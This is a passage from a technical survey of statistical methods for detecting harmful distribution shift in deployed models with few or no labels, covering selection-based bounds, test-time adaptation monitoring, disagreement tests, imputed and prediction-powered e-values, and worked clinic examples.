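where the sum runs over cases 1 to t, P_k is the distribution of case k and P_S is the source distribution. In words, the share of all cases that the monitor wrongly selects must not rise in deployment. None of the other steps assumes anything about the shift. A confidence sequence for the selected share and ordinary confidence bounds for the source quantities then limit the false-alarm probability, as in the labelled test.

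### A shift that breaks the assumption

Suppose doctors at the source clinics placed a ruler beside lesions they found hard to judge, and the error estimator learned to select photographs with rulers. Then a new policy adds rulers to a random fifth of the photographs that would otherwise have none. Rulers don't affect the answers of the model f, so its error rate stays the same. But the selected share rises from 8 to 26.4 percent, and the monitor puts f's error rate at 24.8 percent or more, which makes a false alarm certain with enough data.

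The table compares this with two harmful shifts. All figures are percentages of all cases, and they leave out statistical uncertainty.

| Situation | Selected and wrong | Selected and right | Wrong but not selected | True error rate | Monitor's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 6.4 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| More hard lesions | 20.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Broader definition of melanoma | 7.0 | 1.0 | 18.0 | 25.0 | 6.4 |
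| More rulers | 7.1 | 19.3 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 24.8 |

The third row satisfies Assumption 4.1, but the monitor does not detect the harm because the photographs have not changed. The assumption protects against false alarms but does not improve the monitor's power to detect harm.

Even on the source data, the lower bound is only 6.4 percent, while the true error rate is 10 percent. With a tolerance of five points, the test cannot raise an alarm until the selected share rises from 8 to more than 16.6 percent. Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose a second test, which compares the lower bound with the share of source cases that are selected and that the model gets wrong. At the clinic, this test can raise an alarm at a selected share of 13 percent.

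The second test has more power, but its null hypothesis concerns only the errors that the monitor selects. Suppose the selected errors rise from 6.4 to 12 percent of all cases, while the errors the monitor misses fall from 3.6 percent to zero. The total error rate rises by only two points, well within the tolerance, and Assumption 4.1 still holds. Given enough data, the second test raises an alarm anyway. The theorem that bounds false alarms about the total share of high-error cases applies to the first test, but the main experiments use the second.

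Amoukou and colleagues compared the wrongly selected shares at the end of each stream in their experiments and found that the assumption held in about half of the shifts. In the rest, the excess was often below one percentage point. An operator who knew the excess could subtract it from the lower bound to restore the guarantee, but measuring it requires labels.

They consider such an excess negligible compared with their 20 percent limit on false discoveries. A better comparison is with the tolerance, which was zero in their large experiments. The first test has some slack because the bound ignores the errors that the monitor misses. The second test has none, so even a small excess can eventually cause a false alarm when the selected errors have not increased.

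### Results and two definitions of harm

Amoukou and colleagues created 7,273 shifts from four tabular datasets, on house prices, bicycle hire, credit and health. They removed part of the training data, such as 80 percent of the cases with a high value of one feature, and trained a random forest on the rest. They then gradually reintroduced cases of the missing kind in deployment. The error estimators were poor, with R² values between 0.10 and 0.26.

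Averaged over the datasets, their detector had a power of 0.83 and a false-discovery proportion (here, the share of alarms that were false) of 0.11. The plug-in mean detector had a power of 0.67 and a false-discovery proportion of 0.41, though it had slightly more power than their detector on the health data. The first of Amoukou and colleagues' two tests had fewer false alarms than the second but much less power, and it detected none of the shifts in the house-price data.

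These figures measure each detector against a different standard. Amoukou and colleagues also ran a version of each detector with the true errors, and counted a shift as harmful for that detector if that version raised an alarm. This made 1,218 of the shifts (17 percent) harmful for the mean detector and 2,971 (41 percent) harmful for the other. The percentages were probably even further apart on the bicycle data; in one of the four datasets the counts were 57 and 961 out of 2,129.

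The difference in base rates alone could produce much of the gap in false discoveries. For a detector that catches 80 percent of harmful shifts and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of benign ones, 38 percent of alarms are false when 17 percent of shifts are harmful, but 15 percent are false when 41 percent are harmful. The experiment shows that the selection method reproduces its own labelled version well, even with a weak error estimator, but it doesn't show which detector is better at finding rises in average error.

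The second large experiment used Folktables, which contains US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income classifier for each state and Puerto Rico on data from 2014, then applied each classifier to the others' data over five years. They call a shift harmful if the model's error was higher in deployment than on the calibration data.

| Detector | Power | False-discovery proportion | Mean detection time (shift at case 3,300) |
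|---|---|---|---|
| Selected high-error cases | 0.48 | 0.019 | 3,727 |
| Plug-in mean | 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,945 |

The plug-in detector was practically useless here. The selection method rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed more than half of the harmful shifts, so a clinic could not treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that the model still works.

### Models that adapt during deployment

Some deployed models update themselves on unlabelled inputs, a practice called test-time adaptation. One popular method, TENT, adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident. Adaptation can keep a model accurate after a shift, but it can also make the model much less accurate. In the worst case, the model collapses and assigns every input to the same class.

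*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the selection method to models that adapt at test time. It tracks the running risk of the whole sequence of adapted models and compares it with the original model's source risk. It uses the model's own uncertainty, 1 minus its highest class probability, instead of a separate error estimator.

They also weaken Assumption 4.1. For right and wrong answers, their version says that

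wrongly selected share in deployment ≤ wrongly selected share on the source + missed errors in deployment,

with the deployment shares averaged over time. In the ruler example this still fails, since 19.3 is more than 1.6 + 2.9. But it would allow wrongly selected cases to rise from 1.6 to 4 percent if the monitor missed at least 2.4 points of errors.

For this loss, the condition cannot be weakened further. The true error rate equals the selected share, minus the wrongly selected share, plus the share of missed errors. It is therefore at least the selected share minus the source false discoveries exactly when the condition holds. Because the condition is equivalent to the bound, the proof gives no separate reason to believe either, and the case for the method rests on experiments.

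Schirmer and colleagues choose their thresholds on 1,000 labelled source cases by maximising the F1 score, which balances wrong selections against missed errors. After every update, they run the same cases through the adapted model and choose a new uncertainty threshold. A fixed threshold would not work with TENT, which makes the model more confident over time whether or not it is right. They set the total false-alarm probability to 20 percent, split into 17.5 points for the deployment bound and 2.5 for the source bound. They set the tolerance for classification error to five percentage points.

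With severe noise on ImageNet photographs, the monitor raised an alarm after fewer than 25 batches of images for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It also detected the harmful shift in a dataset of school portraits from different years. It raised no alarm on clean photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose steadily but remained within the tolerance. In a test where a very high learning rate made TENT collapse, the monitor detected the collapse, although its only evidence came from the collapsed model.

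Amoukou and colleagues' bound did much worse in these tests. It raised a false alarm on clean photographs for one adaptation method and missed the severe noise for three of the five models. Its assumption failed in nearly every setting. Amoukou and colleagues did not design the bound for models that change, so these results are weak evidence against using it on a fixed model.

The newer method's weaker assumption can fail when the model is fixed. With adapted models, the assumption held most of the time, apart from slight violations early in some streams. But with severe noise and no adaptation, it failed throughout the stream. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the threshold, which never changes if the model doesn't. The clinic's f is a fixed model, so these results give little reason to expect the assumption to hold for it.

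Uncertainty also worked badly for adaptation methods that change only the model's last layer, because the bound became too loose to detect severe shifts. The distance from an input to the nearest class prototype gave a tighter bound. An operator would have to know which measure suits the model. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires a labelled deployment stream. Methods in a later section use a small number of true labels to correct the predicted ones.

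### Disagreement between models

D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, doesn't estimate errors at all. It asks whether models that do equally well on source data would give different answers on the new inputs. If they would, the source data give little reason to trust any one of them there. The method has three stages:

1. Train the model with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a distribution over possible outputs for each input. The deployed model f predicts with the average of this distribution.
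2. Draw a batch of source inputs that the model was not trained on. Sample many sets of predictions from the distribution, find the set that disagrees with f most often, and record its disagreement rate. Repeat this for many batches.
3. In deployment, compute the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it reaches the 1 − α quantile of the recorded source values.

Once the model is deployed, D3M needs neither the training data nor any retraining, whereas Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs both. The table shows the share of harmful shifts that each method detected at α = 0.10, for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs.

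| Data | D3M, 10 | D3M, 20 | D3M, 50 | Detectron, 10 | Detectron, 20 | Detectron, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Lymph node slides | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The heart disease results varied widely between training runs. With batches of 50, the detection rate averaged 0.69 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33, so a hospital that trained the monitor once could get a very poor one. In a separate test on hospital records, D3M raised few alarms over several years in which the accuracy of a mortality model hardly changed. It also detected the drop in performance when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was used on older patients.

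The paper's guarantee on false positives covers a single batch and an idealised two-class version of D3M that searches all classifiers with low source error. If the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same, this version's false-positive probability is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training cases. This is narrower than a guarantee that D3M raises no alarm unless the error rises.

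The guarantee also defines a shift as harmless only if none of these classifiers disagrees with f more often on the new inputs than on the source inputs. A shift can fail this definition without reducing f's accuracy. Amoukou and colleagues sketch a case where the inputs move to a region in which f is always right but another classifier that fits the source data would answer differently. This could happen at the clinic when the first children arrive. An alarm would then be a false alarm by the clinic's standards, but it wouldn't count as one under the guarantee.

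The paper offers a lemma to close this gap. Let κ be an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, and let e be f's source error. According to the lemma, increased disagreement implies increased error if the disagreement rate rises by at least 2(κ + e). But no shift can meet that condition, because the rise is the change in the probability of a single event, that the two classifiers disagree, and this change is at most κ. The converse does hold, because if f's error rises while the labelling rule stays the same, the true rule is itself a classifier that disagrees with f more often than before.

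Even then D3M can miss the harm, because it compares only the largest disagreement on source data with the largest after the shift. Suppose one classifier disagrees with f on 15 percent of source inputs, and another's disagreement rises from 2 to 12 percent after the shift. If no classifier disagrees with f on more than 15 percent of the new inputs, the maximum has not risen. The paper proves that the detection rate in such cases is only of the order of α, however large the batch. This is less likely when f is more accurate, because classifiers with a low source error can then disagree with f on fewer source inputs.

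Amoukou and colleagues compared their method with Detectron on health data. With 8,593 deployment cases, Detectron detected 98 percent of harmful shifts, but 60 percent of its alarms were false. Their method detected 74 percent of harmful shifts, and 4 percent of its alarms were false. Detectron also raised alarms on 1,126 of 1,700 batches of 100 cases that came before any shift. A correctly calibrated test should raise such false alarms at about its nominal rate, so the set-up may have been faulty.

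D3M's guarantee covers only one batch, so a clinic that tests repeatedly also faces a growing risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent batches at α = 0.10, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 88 percent.

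## Betting on imputed labels

An imputed label is a predicted label used in place of a missing true one. The plug-in approach in the previous section similarly replaces true errors with predicted ones. This kind of substitution can invalidate an e-process's false-alarm guarantee.

Suppose the clinic tolerates an error rate of 10 percent and f is wrong on exactly 10 percent of cases, so the null hypothesis is true. With true labels, the clinic could set Z = 1 for a wrong answer and multiply its wealth by 1 + (Z − 0.1), which has a mean of 1. Without them, it bets on the output of an error estimator, which reports errors in 15 percent of cases. The factor now has a mean of 1 + (0.15 − 0.1) = 1.05, and its growth rate is

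0.15 × ln 1.9 + 0.85 × ln 0.9 ≈ 0.0067 per case.

The wealth reaches 20 after about 450 cases, and a false alarm is certain in the long run. A monitor that learns its bets would raise the false alarm sooner, since the best bet needs only about 245 cases. Conversely, if f's error rate doubles to 20 percent but the estimator reports errors in only 8 percent of cases, the wealth shrinks and the clinic never learns of the harm. The next section includes an experiment with naive imputation on forest-cover data.

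The clinic could instead test whether the estimated error rate is still 15 percent. Both sides of that comparison contain the same bias, so it cancels. Tenzer and colleagues base their imputed e-statistic on this idea.

### Soft-rank e-values

Suppose an analyst computes a nonnegative score R₀ from the observed data and scores R₁, …, R_M from M other data sets, and that all M + 1 scores are exchangeable if the null hypothesis is true. The **soft-rank e-value** is

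E = (M + 1)·R₀/(R₀ + R₁ + … + R_M).

With M = 3, an observed score of 8 and other scores of 4, 5 and 3, it equals 4 × 8/20 = 1.6.

This is an e-value because its expected value under exchangeability is 1. In the example, each of the four scores was equally likely to be the observed one, so the e-value was equally likely to be 1.6, 0.8, 1.0 or 0.6, which average to 1. In general, the M + 1 possible values add up to M + 1.

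The average in the denominator has to include the observed score. *Anytime-Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (Grünwald, Henzi and Lardy, 2022) uses this construction to test whether two variables are independent given a third, and proves that dividing by the average of the other scores alone gives a mean above 1. In the example, doing so would give 2, 0.75, 1 or 0.53, with an average of 1.07.

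The name comes from a comparison with the rank p-value, which is the share of the M + 1 scores that are at least as large as the observed one. Here the rank p-value is 1/4, while 1/E is 0.625. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* shows that 1/E is never smaller than the rank p-value, so the soft-rank e-value has no advantage in a single test at a fixed level. A monitor uses the soft-rank e-value because it can multiply e-values from successive batches.

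The choice of score determines the power. *Besag-Clifford e-values for unnormalized testing* (Dombowsky, Engelhardt and Ramdas, 2026) shows that if the score is proportional to the likelihood ratio and the other data sets are independent draws from the null distribution, the soft-rank e-value approaches the likelihood ratio as M grows. Exponential scores, for example, give the likelihood ratio for testing exchangeability against the alternative that the first of several normal observations has a raised mean (*Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values*, 2023).

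The test is still valid when M is small, but it is slower. For small bets, the growth rate is about M/(M + 1) times what it would be with unlimited draws, or 75 percent for M = 3 and 97 percent for M = 32.

### The imputed e-statistic

Suppose that each week a specialist labels 15 of the clinic's new photographs, and 30 others stay unlabelled. To monitor the error rate, the clinic sets Y = 1 when f's answer is wrong. At each step, Tenzer and colleagues' method works as follows:

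1. Fit a model on the n labelled cases, using a learning algorithm chosen in advance.
2. Use this model to predict labels for the N unlabelled inputs.
3. Compute a positive score K from the predicted labels. Tenzer and colleagues use the sum of exp(γỹ) over the predictions ỹ, where γ > 0.
4. Draw M new data sets from the null distribution, each with n labelled and N unlabelled cases. Repeat the first three steps on each, including the fitting.
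5. Multiply the wealth by (M + 1)·K₀/(K₀ + K₁ + … + K_M), where K₀ is the score from the real data.

If the four scores in the earlier example came from one week's data and three null data sets, the clinic would multiply its wealth by 1.6.

With an unlimited number of null data sets, the factor would be

K(predicted labels)/E₀[K(predicted labels)],

where E₀ is the mean under the null distribution. For yes-or-no predictions, this is a familiar bet. Let s be the share of positive predictions in the batch, s₀ its mean under the null distribution and g = e^γ − 1. The score is N(1 + g·s), so the factor equals

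(1 + g·s)/(1 + g·s₀) = 1 + b(s − s₀), with b = g/(1 + g·s₀).

The clinic bets on the share of positive imputed labels just as it bet on flags. With s₀ = 0.15 and g = 1, a batch in which the model predicts errors for 25 percent of the inputs multiplies the wealth by 1.25/1.15 ≈ 1.09. A larger γ means a larger bet, and the clinic can learn γ from earlier steps.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real data and the M null data sets are exchangeable, and they stay exchangeable after the clinic processes each the same way. The factor therefore has a conditional mean of 1, and the wealth is a test martingale. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, because a model that predicts far too many errors on the real data does so on the null data sets too.

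The model's accuracy does affect power. If the model guesses at random, the scores have the same distribution before and after a shift, and the wealth does not tend to grow. Tenzer and colleagues prove that, for binary inputs and labels, the factor's mean exceeds 1 under suitable alternatives even when the model is inaccurate. However, a mean above 1 guarantees growth only if the bet is small enough.

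### What the clinic has to supply

On its own, high wealth is evidence only that the real data and the null data sets have different distributions. To conclude that the frequency of errors has changed, the clinic must assume label shift. Since Y = 1 now marks a wrong answer, label shift means that the cases f gets wrong have the same distribution as before, and so do the cases it gets right. A new camera could easily violate this assumption. To conclude instead that P(Y | X) has changed, the clinic must assume that the distribution of inputs has not.

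The clinic also needs new true labels at every step, unless it accepts a much weaker test. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, including one that ignores the new labels, so the clinic could impute labels with a model it trained long ago. But the test would then monitor only the inputs.

The clinic must draw fresh null data sets at every step. Reusing them would make the factors dependent, for the same reason that ranks against a fixed calibration sample are dependent. Tenzer and colleagues use M = 128 in their simulations. With 15 labelled and 30 unlabelled cases per data set, each step needs 1,920 labelled and 3,840 unlabelled null cases, and 500 steps need 960,000 labelled cases, which is more than any clinic has in its archive.

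If the clinic tolerates a higher error rate than on the source distribution, it needs null data sets with exactly the tolerated rate. Under label shift, it can build them by choosing "right" and "wrong" labels in the required proportion and drawing a source case with each label. For binary inputs and labels, Tenzer and colleagues prove that the test also remains valid if the true error rate is lower than the rate in the null data sets.

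### When the null data sets are wrong

In practice, the clinic will estimate the null distribution from its archive and draw the data sets from the estimate. Write P₀ᵗ for the true null distribution of the whole history up to step t, and P̂₀ᵗ for the estimated one. If the factors use exact means under the estimate, Tenzer and colleagues show that

P(false alarm by step t) ≤ α + d_TV(P₀ᵗ, P̂₀ᵗ),

where d_TV is the total variation distance. The proof is short. If the data really came from the estimated distribution, the wealth would be a test martingale, and Ville's inequality would limit the probability of an alarm to α. Replacing the estimated distribution with the true one can change the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance.

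The distance is between entire histories, so a small error in the estimate adds up. Suppose the clinic estimates a source error rate of 10 percent from 1,000 archived cases, when the true rate is 11 percent. An error of about this size is typical for that many cases. With 15 labelled cases per step, the labels alone contribute a distance of about 0.16 after 10 steps, 0.47 after 100 and 0.84 after 500. If the estimate stays fixed, the distance tends to 1 and the bound becomes useless. Grünwald and colleagues give the same warning about a very similar bound for their own test.

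False alarms would occur here, though the useless bound alone doesn't prove it. A likelihood ratio bet on the clinic's labels could grow by about 0.008 per step from the mistake in the archive alone, which is enough for a false alarm after about 370 steps. This happens because, by a result of Dombowsky and colleagues, drawing from the wrong distribution multiplies the e-value by a constant when the score is the likelihood ratio and M is large. A constant of 1.01 hardly affects a single e-value, but it makes the product of 300 of them about 20 times too large.

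Even if the clinic keeps collecting null data while monitoring, the bound on the distance grows over time. Tenzer and colleagues show this for binary inputs and labels, where the clinic adds M₁ labelled and M₂ unlabelled null cases at every step and updates its estimate. Their bound grows with the square root of the number of steps. To keep the labelled part of this bound below 0.05 for 500 steps of 15 labelled cases each, with 95 percent confidence, the clinic would need more than a billion new labelled null cases per step. The number is this large mostly because the proof adds up total variation distances. A rough calculation that adds up Kullback–Leibler divergences instead gives about 30,000 per step, which is still far more than any clinic could collect.

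No smaller quantity can replace the total variation distance without further assumptions. *Reconciling model-X and doubly robust approaches to conditional independence testing* (2022) proves that, for a related test with a fixed sample size, the worst-case excess error is at least this distance. An operator could still do better with a particular score, because the worst case is taken over all scores.

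### Simulations and the source of the evidence

Tenzer and colleagues first tested the method on binary inputs and labels. Under label shift, the share of positive labels was 50 percent in the null data and 52 percent in the stream. Each step brought 15 labelled cases and either 30 or 135 unlabelled ones, and each of the 500 runs lasted 500 steps. The correlation between input and label was 0.3 or 0.7.

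Tenzer and colleagues compared the imputed e-statistic with a likelihood ratio test on the labels, another on the unlabelled inputs, and a prediction-powered test. They also averaged these three baselines, with weights learned from earlier steps, and checked whether adding the imputed e-statistic to the average raised its power. Prediction-powered tests use true labels to correct the average prediction, as the next section explains, and *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) extends them to every inference procedure based on e-values.

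With a correlation of 0.3 and 30 unlabelled cases, the imputed e-statistic was more powerful than the best single baseline at most steps, and it clearly improved the average. With 135 unlabelled cases, the improvement was smaller. With a correlation of 0.7 and 30 unlabelled cases, the imputed e-statistic eventually matched the test on the inputs, which was the best baseline. With 135, the test on the inputs was best, and its power quickly approached 1.

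The unlabelled data contained little evidence of a shift at low correlation, so they can explain little of the gains there. The table gives the highest growth rate per step, calculated from the simulation settings, that each approach could reach if the new rates were known. The last column assumes that the fitted model predicts a positive label when its estimated probability exceeds one half.

| Correlation and unlabelled cases | Labels alone | Unlabelled inputs alone | Product of both | Imputed e-statistic |
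|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 30 | 0.012 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| 0.3, 135 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 0.7, 30 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 0.7, 135 | 0.012 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.018 |

In the first row, the unlabelled inputs could add at most 18 percent to the growth rate from the labels. Most of the imputed e-statistic's evidence also comes from the labels, through the fitted model. The model predicts a positive label for every input if at least 10 of the 15 true labels are positive, and a negative label for every input if at most 5 are. Under the null hypothesis, each case occurs in 15 percent of steps. At the new rate, all-positive predictions occur in 19 percent of steps and all-negative predictions in 12 percent.

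The imputed e-statistic probably won at low correlation because it found good bets sooner. It has only one number to learn and tests only for a rise. The likelihood ratio tests have to estimate a new rate that is very close to the old one, and poor early estimates reduce their wealth. The original prediction-powered test was also at a disadvantage because it could bet on a fall as well as a rise. When Tenzer and colleagues repeated the comparison with a one-sided version, it did better, but adding the imputed e-statistic still helped.

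The comparison omits a strong alternative, which is to multiply the likelihood ratios of the labelled and unlabelled batches. This is valid because the two batches are independent at each step, and it makes their growth rates add. Tenzer and colleagues averaged the ratios instead, which loses part of the evidence. A clinic that trusts the label shift assumption and knows its null distribution should try the product first.

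For concept shift, the distribution of inputs stayed fixed while the probability of a positive label rose by two percentage points for both values of the input, for example from 40 to 42 percent and from 70 to 72 percent. The imputed e-statistic was the most powerful method at both correlations. Tenzer and colleagues say this is because only their test bets on unlabelled data against the conditional null hypothesis.

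Under concept shift, the unlabelled inputs contain no evidence about the shift, because they have the same distribution whether or not the null hypothesis is true and are independent of the labelled cases. Averaging any imputed e-statistic over all the unlabelled inputs and null data sets that might have been drawn, while keeping the labelled cases fixed, still gives an e-value. Its growth rate is at least as high as the original's, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The method's advantage under concept shift must therefore come from how it bets on the labelled cases.

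The score also limits which shifts the method can detect. When Tenzer and colleagues raised the probability of a positive label by two points for one value of the input and lowered it by two points for the other, their test and all the baselines performed poorly.

### Language models and census data

Tenzer and colleagues next asked whether one language model answers mathematics questions more accurately than another. Both were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with model A based on Llama 3.1 8B and model B on Qwen2.5 7B. The label records whether an answer is correct, and the null distribution comes from a large set of model A's answers. Operators often face a similar situation in monitoring, when they have years of data on an old system and few labels for its replacement.

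In the first comparison, the input was only the name of the benchmark each question came from. Both models answered 80 percent of the questions correctly on one benchmark; on the other, model A scored 50 percent and model B 53.5 percent. With 10 labelled and 90 unlabelled cases per step, the imputed e-statistic was more powerful than every baseline. But benchmark names contain no information about model B's answers, so this result, too, must come from better bets on the labelled cases.

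The second comparison used label shift. The input recorded whether a model's answer agreed with that of a judge, Qwen2.5 14B. Model A was right 58 percent of the time and agreed with the judge 55 percent of the time. Model B was right 59.4 percent of the time and agreed with the judge 55.7 percent of the time. Each step had 10 labelled cases and either 10 or 60 unlabelled ones. With 10 unlabelled cases per step, all the tests had low power over 800 steps, though adding the imputed e-statistic helped more than it did with 60.

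Here label shift means that the judge agrees equally often with both models' right answers, and likewise with their wrong answers. This is doubtful, because the judge belongs to the same family as model B and may make similar mistakes. If it agreed with model B's wrong answers two percentage points more often than with model A's, overall agreement would rise by about 0.8 points, which is more than the entire 0.7-point difference in the experiment. Model B could then cause a false alarm even if it were as accurate as model A.

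Tenzer and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate with an estimated null distribution, and it stayed below 5 percent. But they used the same model as both A and B, so label shift held automatically. The check is evidence that the method is robust to errors in the null distribution over runs of this length, but it can't reveal a biased judge.

The third study used California census data to test whether more people had private health insurance in 2019 than in 2017. The inputs included income, sex, employment and disabilities. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, made the predictions using the labelled cases as context, which avoided training a new model at every step. Each step used 50 labelled people, 100 unlabelled people and only two null data sets. With so few null data sets, no factor could exceed 3, and the growth rate was probably about a third lower than many null data sets would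 have allowed. Over 100 runs, the imputed e-statistic still outperformed the prediction-powered test and the likelihood ratio test on the labels.

This is better evidence for the method than the binary simulations, because with so many kinds of input, a likelihood ratio for the inputs would be hard to write down, which is why Tenzer and colleagues left out that baseline. They report that the distribution of inputs given insurance status was the same in both years, as label shift requires. But income, one of the inputs, often rises over two years among both insured and uninsured people. If it did here, some of the evidence for wider coverage could come from higher incomes. Their false-alarm check would not have detected this effect, because it used the same year for the null data and the stream.

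## Correcting predicted labels with a few true ones

Predicted labels are easy to get, but their bias can cause false alarms. The clinic can get only a few true labels, which don't have this bias. Prediction-powered inference uses predictions for all cases and estimates their bias from a few randomly chosen cases with true labels. Monitors built this way keep their false-alarm guarantee under any kind of shift and with any predictor, even a poor one.

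Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate a mean by

(average prediction on the unlabelled cases) − (average of prediction minus truth on the labelled cases).

Suppose the clinic wants to know f's error rate and has an error estimator that predicts which answers are wrong. The table uses the same four situations that illustrated Amoukou and colleagues' label-free bound. The last column shows how many true labels the corrected estimate needs for a given precision, compared with simply averaging true labels, when unlabelled cases are plentiful.

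| Situation | Predicted error rate | Bias of the predictions | Corrected error rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 8.0% | −2.0 points | 10.0% | 57% |
| More hard lesions | 21.6% | −1.4 points | 23.0% | 26% |
| Broader definition of melanoma | 8.0% | −17.0 points | 25.0% | 86% |
| More rulers | 26.4% | +16.4 points | 10.0% | 217% |

The corrected estimate is right on average in every row. It reveals the harm from the new definition of melanoma, which no monitor without labels could detect, and it avoids the false alarm that the rulers caused. The clinic doesn't have to assume anything about the shift, because it measures the bias on deployment cases. But the labelled cases must be a random sample of the same stream. If the specialist labels only lesions that look difficult, the measured bias will be wrong for the others.

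In the last row, bad predictions make the estimate less precise than it would be with the true labels alone. The estimate's precision depends on how much the difference between prediction and truth varies from case to case. Once the rulers distort the estimator's predictions, this difference varies more than the true errors do, and the clinic would need fewer than half as many labels if it ignored the predictions.

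Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the difference estimator. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. Their confidence intervals are valid for a single look at the data.

### A prediction-powered e-value

In *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert apply the same correction to bets. If the clinic had every label, it would multiply its wealth by the usual factor e(Z) = 1 + b(Z − c), where Z is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and c is the tolerated error rate. With few labels, it handles each case as follows:

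1. Choose the bet b before the case arrives.
2. Look at the input and predict the error. Call the prediction Z̃.
3. Request the true label with a known probability ρ, which may depend on the input and on earlier cases.
4. Without a label, multiply the wealth by e(Z̃). With a label, multiply it by e(Z̃) + (e(Z) − e(Z̃))/ρ.

Dividing by ρ lets each labelled case stand for 1/ρ cases. If we hold the case fixed and average over the random decision to label it, the factor's mean is

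(1 − ρ)·e(Z̃) + ρ·[e(Z̃) + (e(Z) − e(Z̃))/ρ] = e(Z).

The prediction cancels in expectation, so the factor has the same mean, given the past, as the fully labelled one. If the fully labelled wealth is a test supermartingale, the prediction-powered wealth is too, and Ville's inequality applies.

For example, let c = 0.2, b = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1. An unlabelled case multiplies the wealth by 1.08 if the estimator predicts an error and by 0.98 if it doesn't. A labelled case uses the same factors if the prediction was correct. If the case is labelled and the estimator missed an error by f, the factor is 0.98 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.98. If the estimator predicted an error but the label shows that f was right, the factor is 1.08 − 1 = 0.08, so one such mistake reduces the clinic's wealth by 92 percent.

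With a larger bet or a smaller ρ, that last factor would be negative, and Ville's inequality requires nonnegative wealth. Let e_min and e_max be the smallest and largest values of e. The worst labelled case has a true factor of e_min and a predicted factor of e_max, which gives

(e_min − (1 − ρ)·e_max)/ρ.

This is nonnegative only if

ρ ≥ 1 − e_min/e_max.

The condition applies to every case, including those where the estimator is very confident.

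The clinic can retrain the error estimator after every new label, because each prediction uses only earlier labels. The original method of Angelopoulos and colleagues needs a predictor trained on separate data, so some of the labels may have to be set aside for training. Csillag and colleagues compared the methods by estimating how common diabetes is from survey answers, with true diagnoses for about 1 percent of people. Their intervals were narrower than those from the original method or from the labels alone. The uncorrected predictions gave an interval that excluded the true value.

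### The price of few labels

The condition on ρ limits the size of the bets. With a tolerated error rate of 0.2, the factor ranges from 1 − 0.2b to 1 + 0.8b, so the condition becomes

b ≤ ρ/(1 − 0.8ρ).

If the clinic can label 0.5 percent of cases, b can be at most 0.00502, about one thousandth of the full range of 0 to 5. Even if f were wrong on every case and the estimator predicted every error, each case would multiply the wealth by only 1.004, so it would take about 750 cases to reach the alarm threshold of 20.

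With so few labels, it isn't obvious that predictions help at all. An appendix to *Prediction-Powered E-Values* gives an exact formula for the growth rate:

(1 − ρ)·E[ln e(Z̃)] + ρ·E[ln(e(Z̃) + (e(Z) − e(Z̃))/ρ)].

The table uses it to compare the best constant bets when f's error rate rises above the tolerated 20 percent at the first case. The entries are the numbers of cases needed to reach a wealth of 20 when 0.5 percent of cases have true labels. The imperfect estimator misses a fifth of f's errors and reports errors in 2.7 percent of the cases that f gets right.

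| New error rate | Labels alone | Perfect estimator | Imperfect estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 81,000 | 12,000 | 35,000 |
| 40% | 5,700 | 3,000 | 4,400 |
| 100% | 400 | 750 | 810 |

Predictions help most when the rise is small. After a very large rise, a clinic does better if it bets only on labelled cases, because it can bet almost everything on each one and raise an alarm after two labelled errors in a row.

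Csillag and colleagues also prove a general lower bound on the growth rate, which is the rate of the fully labelled test minus a constant times the average distance between predicted and true labels. The theorem requires that the factors change smoothly with the label and that ρ exceed its minimum by some margin. At the minimum, a single false prediction on a labelled case can permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

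Better predictions therefore bring the test closer to its fully labelled version, but that version makes the same tiny bets. After a rise to 40 percent, its wealth grows about 100 times more slowly than that of a fully labelled test with the best bet. The predictions also have to be accurate case by case, because an estimator that predicts the right number of errors but assigns them to the wrong cases still slows the growth of wealth.

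### Choosing which cases to label

Because the method divides by ρ, the clinic can request labels more often for some inputs than for others without introducing bias. It makes sense to request more labels where the estimator is likely to be wrong. Csillag and colleagues derive an approximately optimal rule that sets ρ from the expected ratio between the true and the predicted factor. They describe part of the derivation as "slightly handwavy", but a poor rule would reduce only the test's power, since any known probability above the minimum gives a valid test.

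When labels are scarce, a clinic has little room to move them from easy cases to hard ones. Every case needs at least the minimum probability of being labeled, so a clinic that bets as much as its budget allows has no labels left to move. It could free some by betting less. *Who Drifted* (2026), which uses prediction-powered e-values to monitor evaluations of language models, cites a related result by Sfyraki and Wang, who proved that, for prediction-powered estimates of a mean, choosing labels adaptively by uncertainty is asymptotically no better than a fixed budget.

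The clinic must also know the probability that each case gets a true label. If the clinic doesn't choose which cases get labels, and labels arrive more often for some outcomes than for others, the correction no longer works (see the next section).

### The forest-cover experiments

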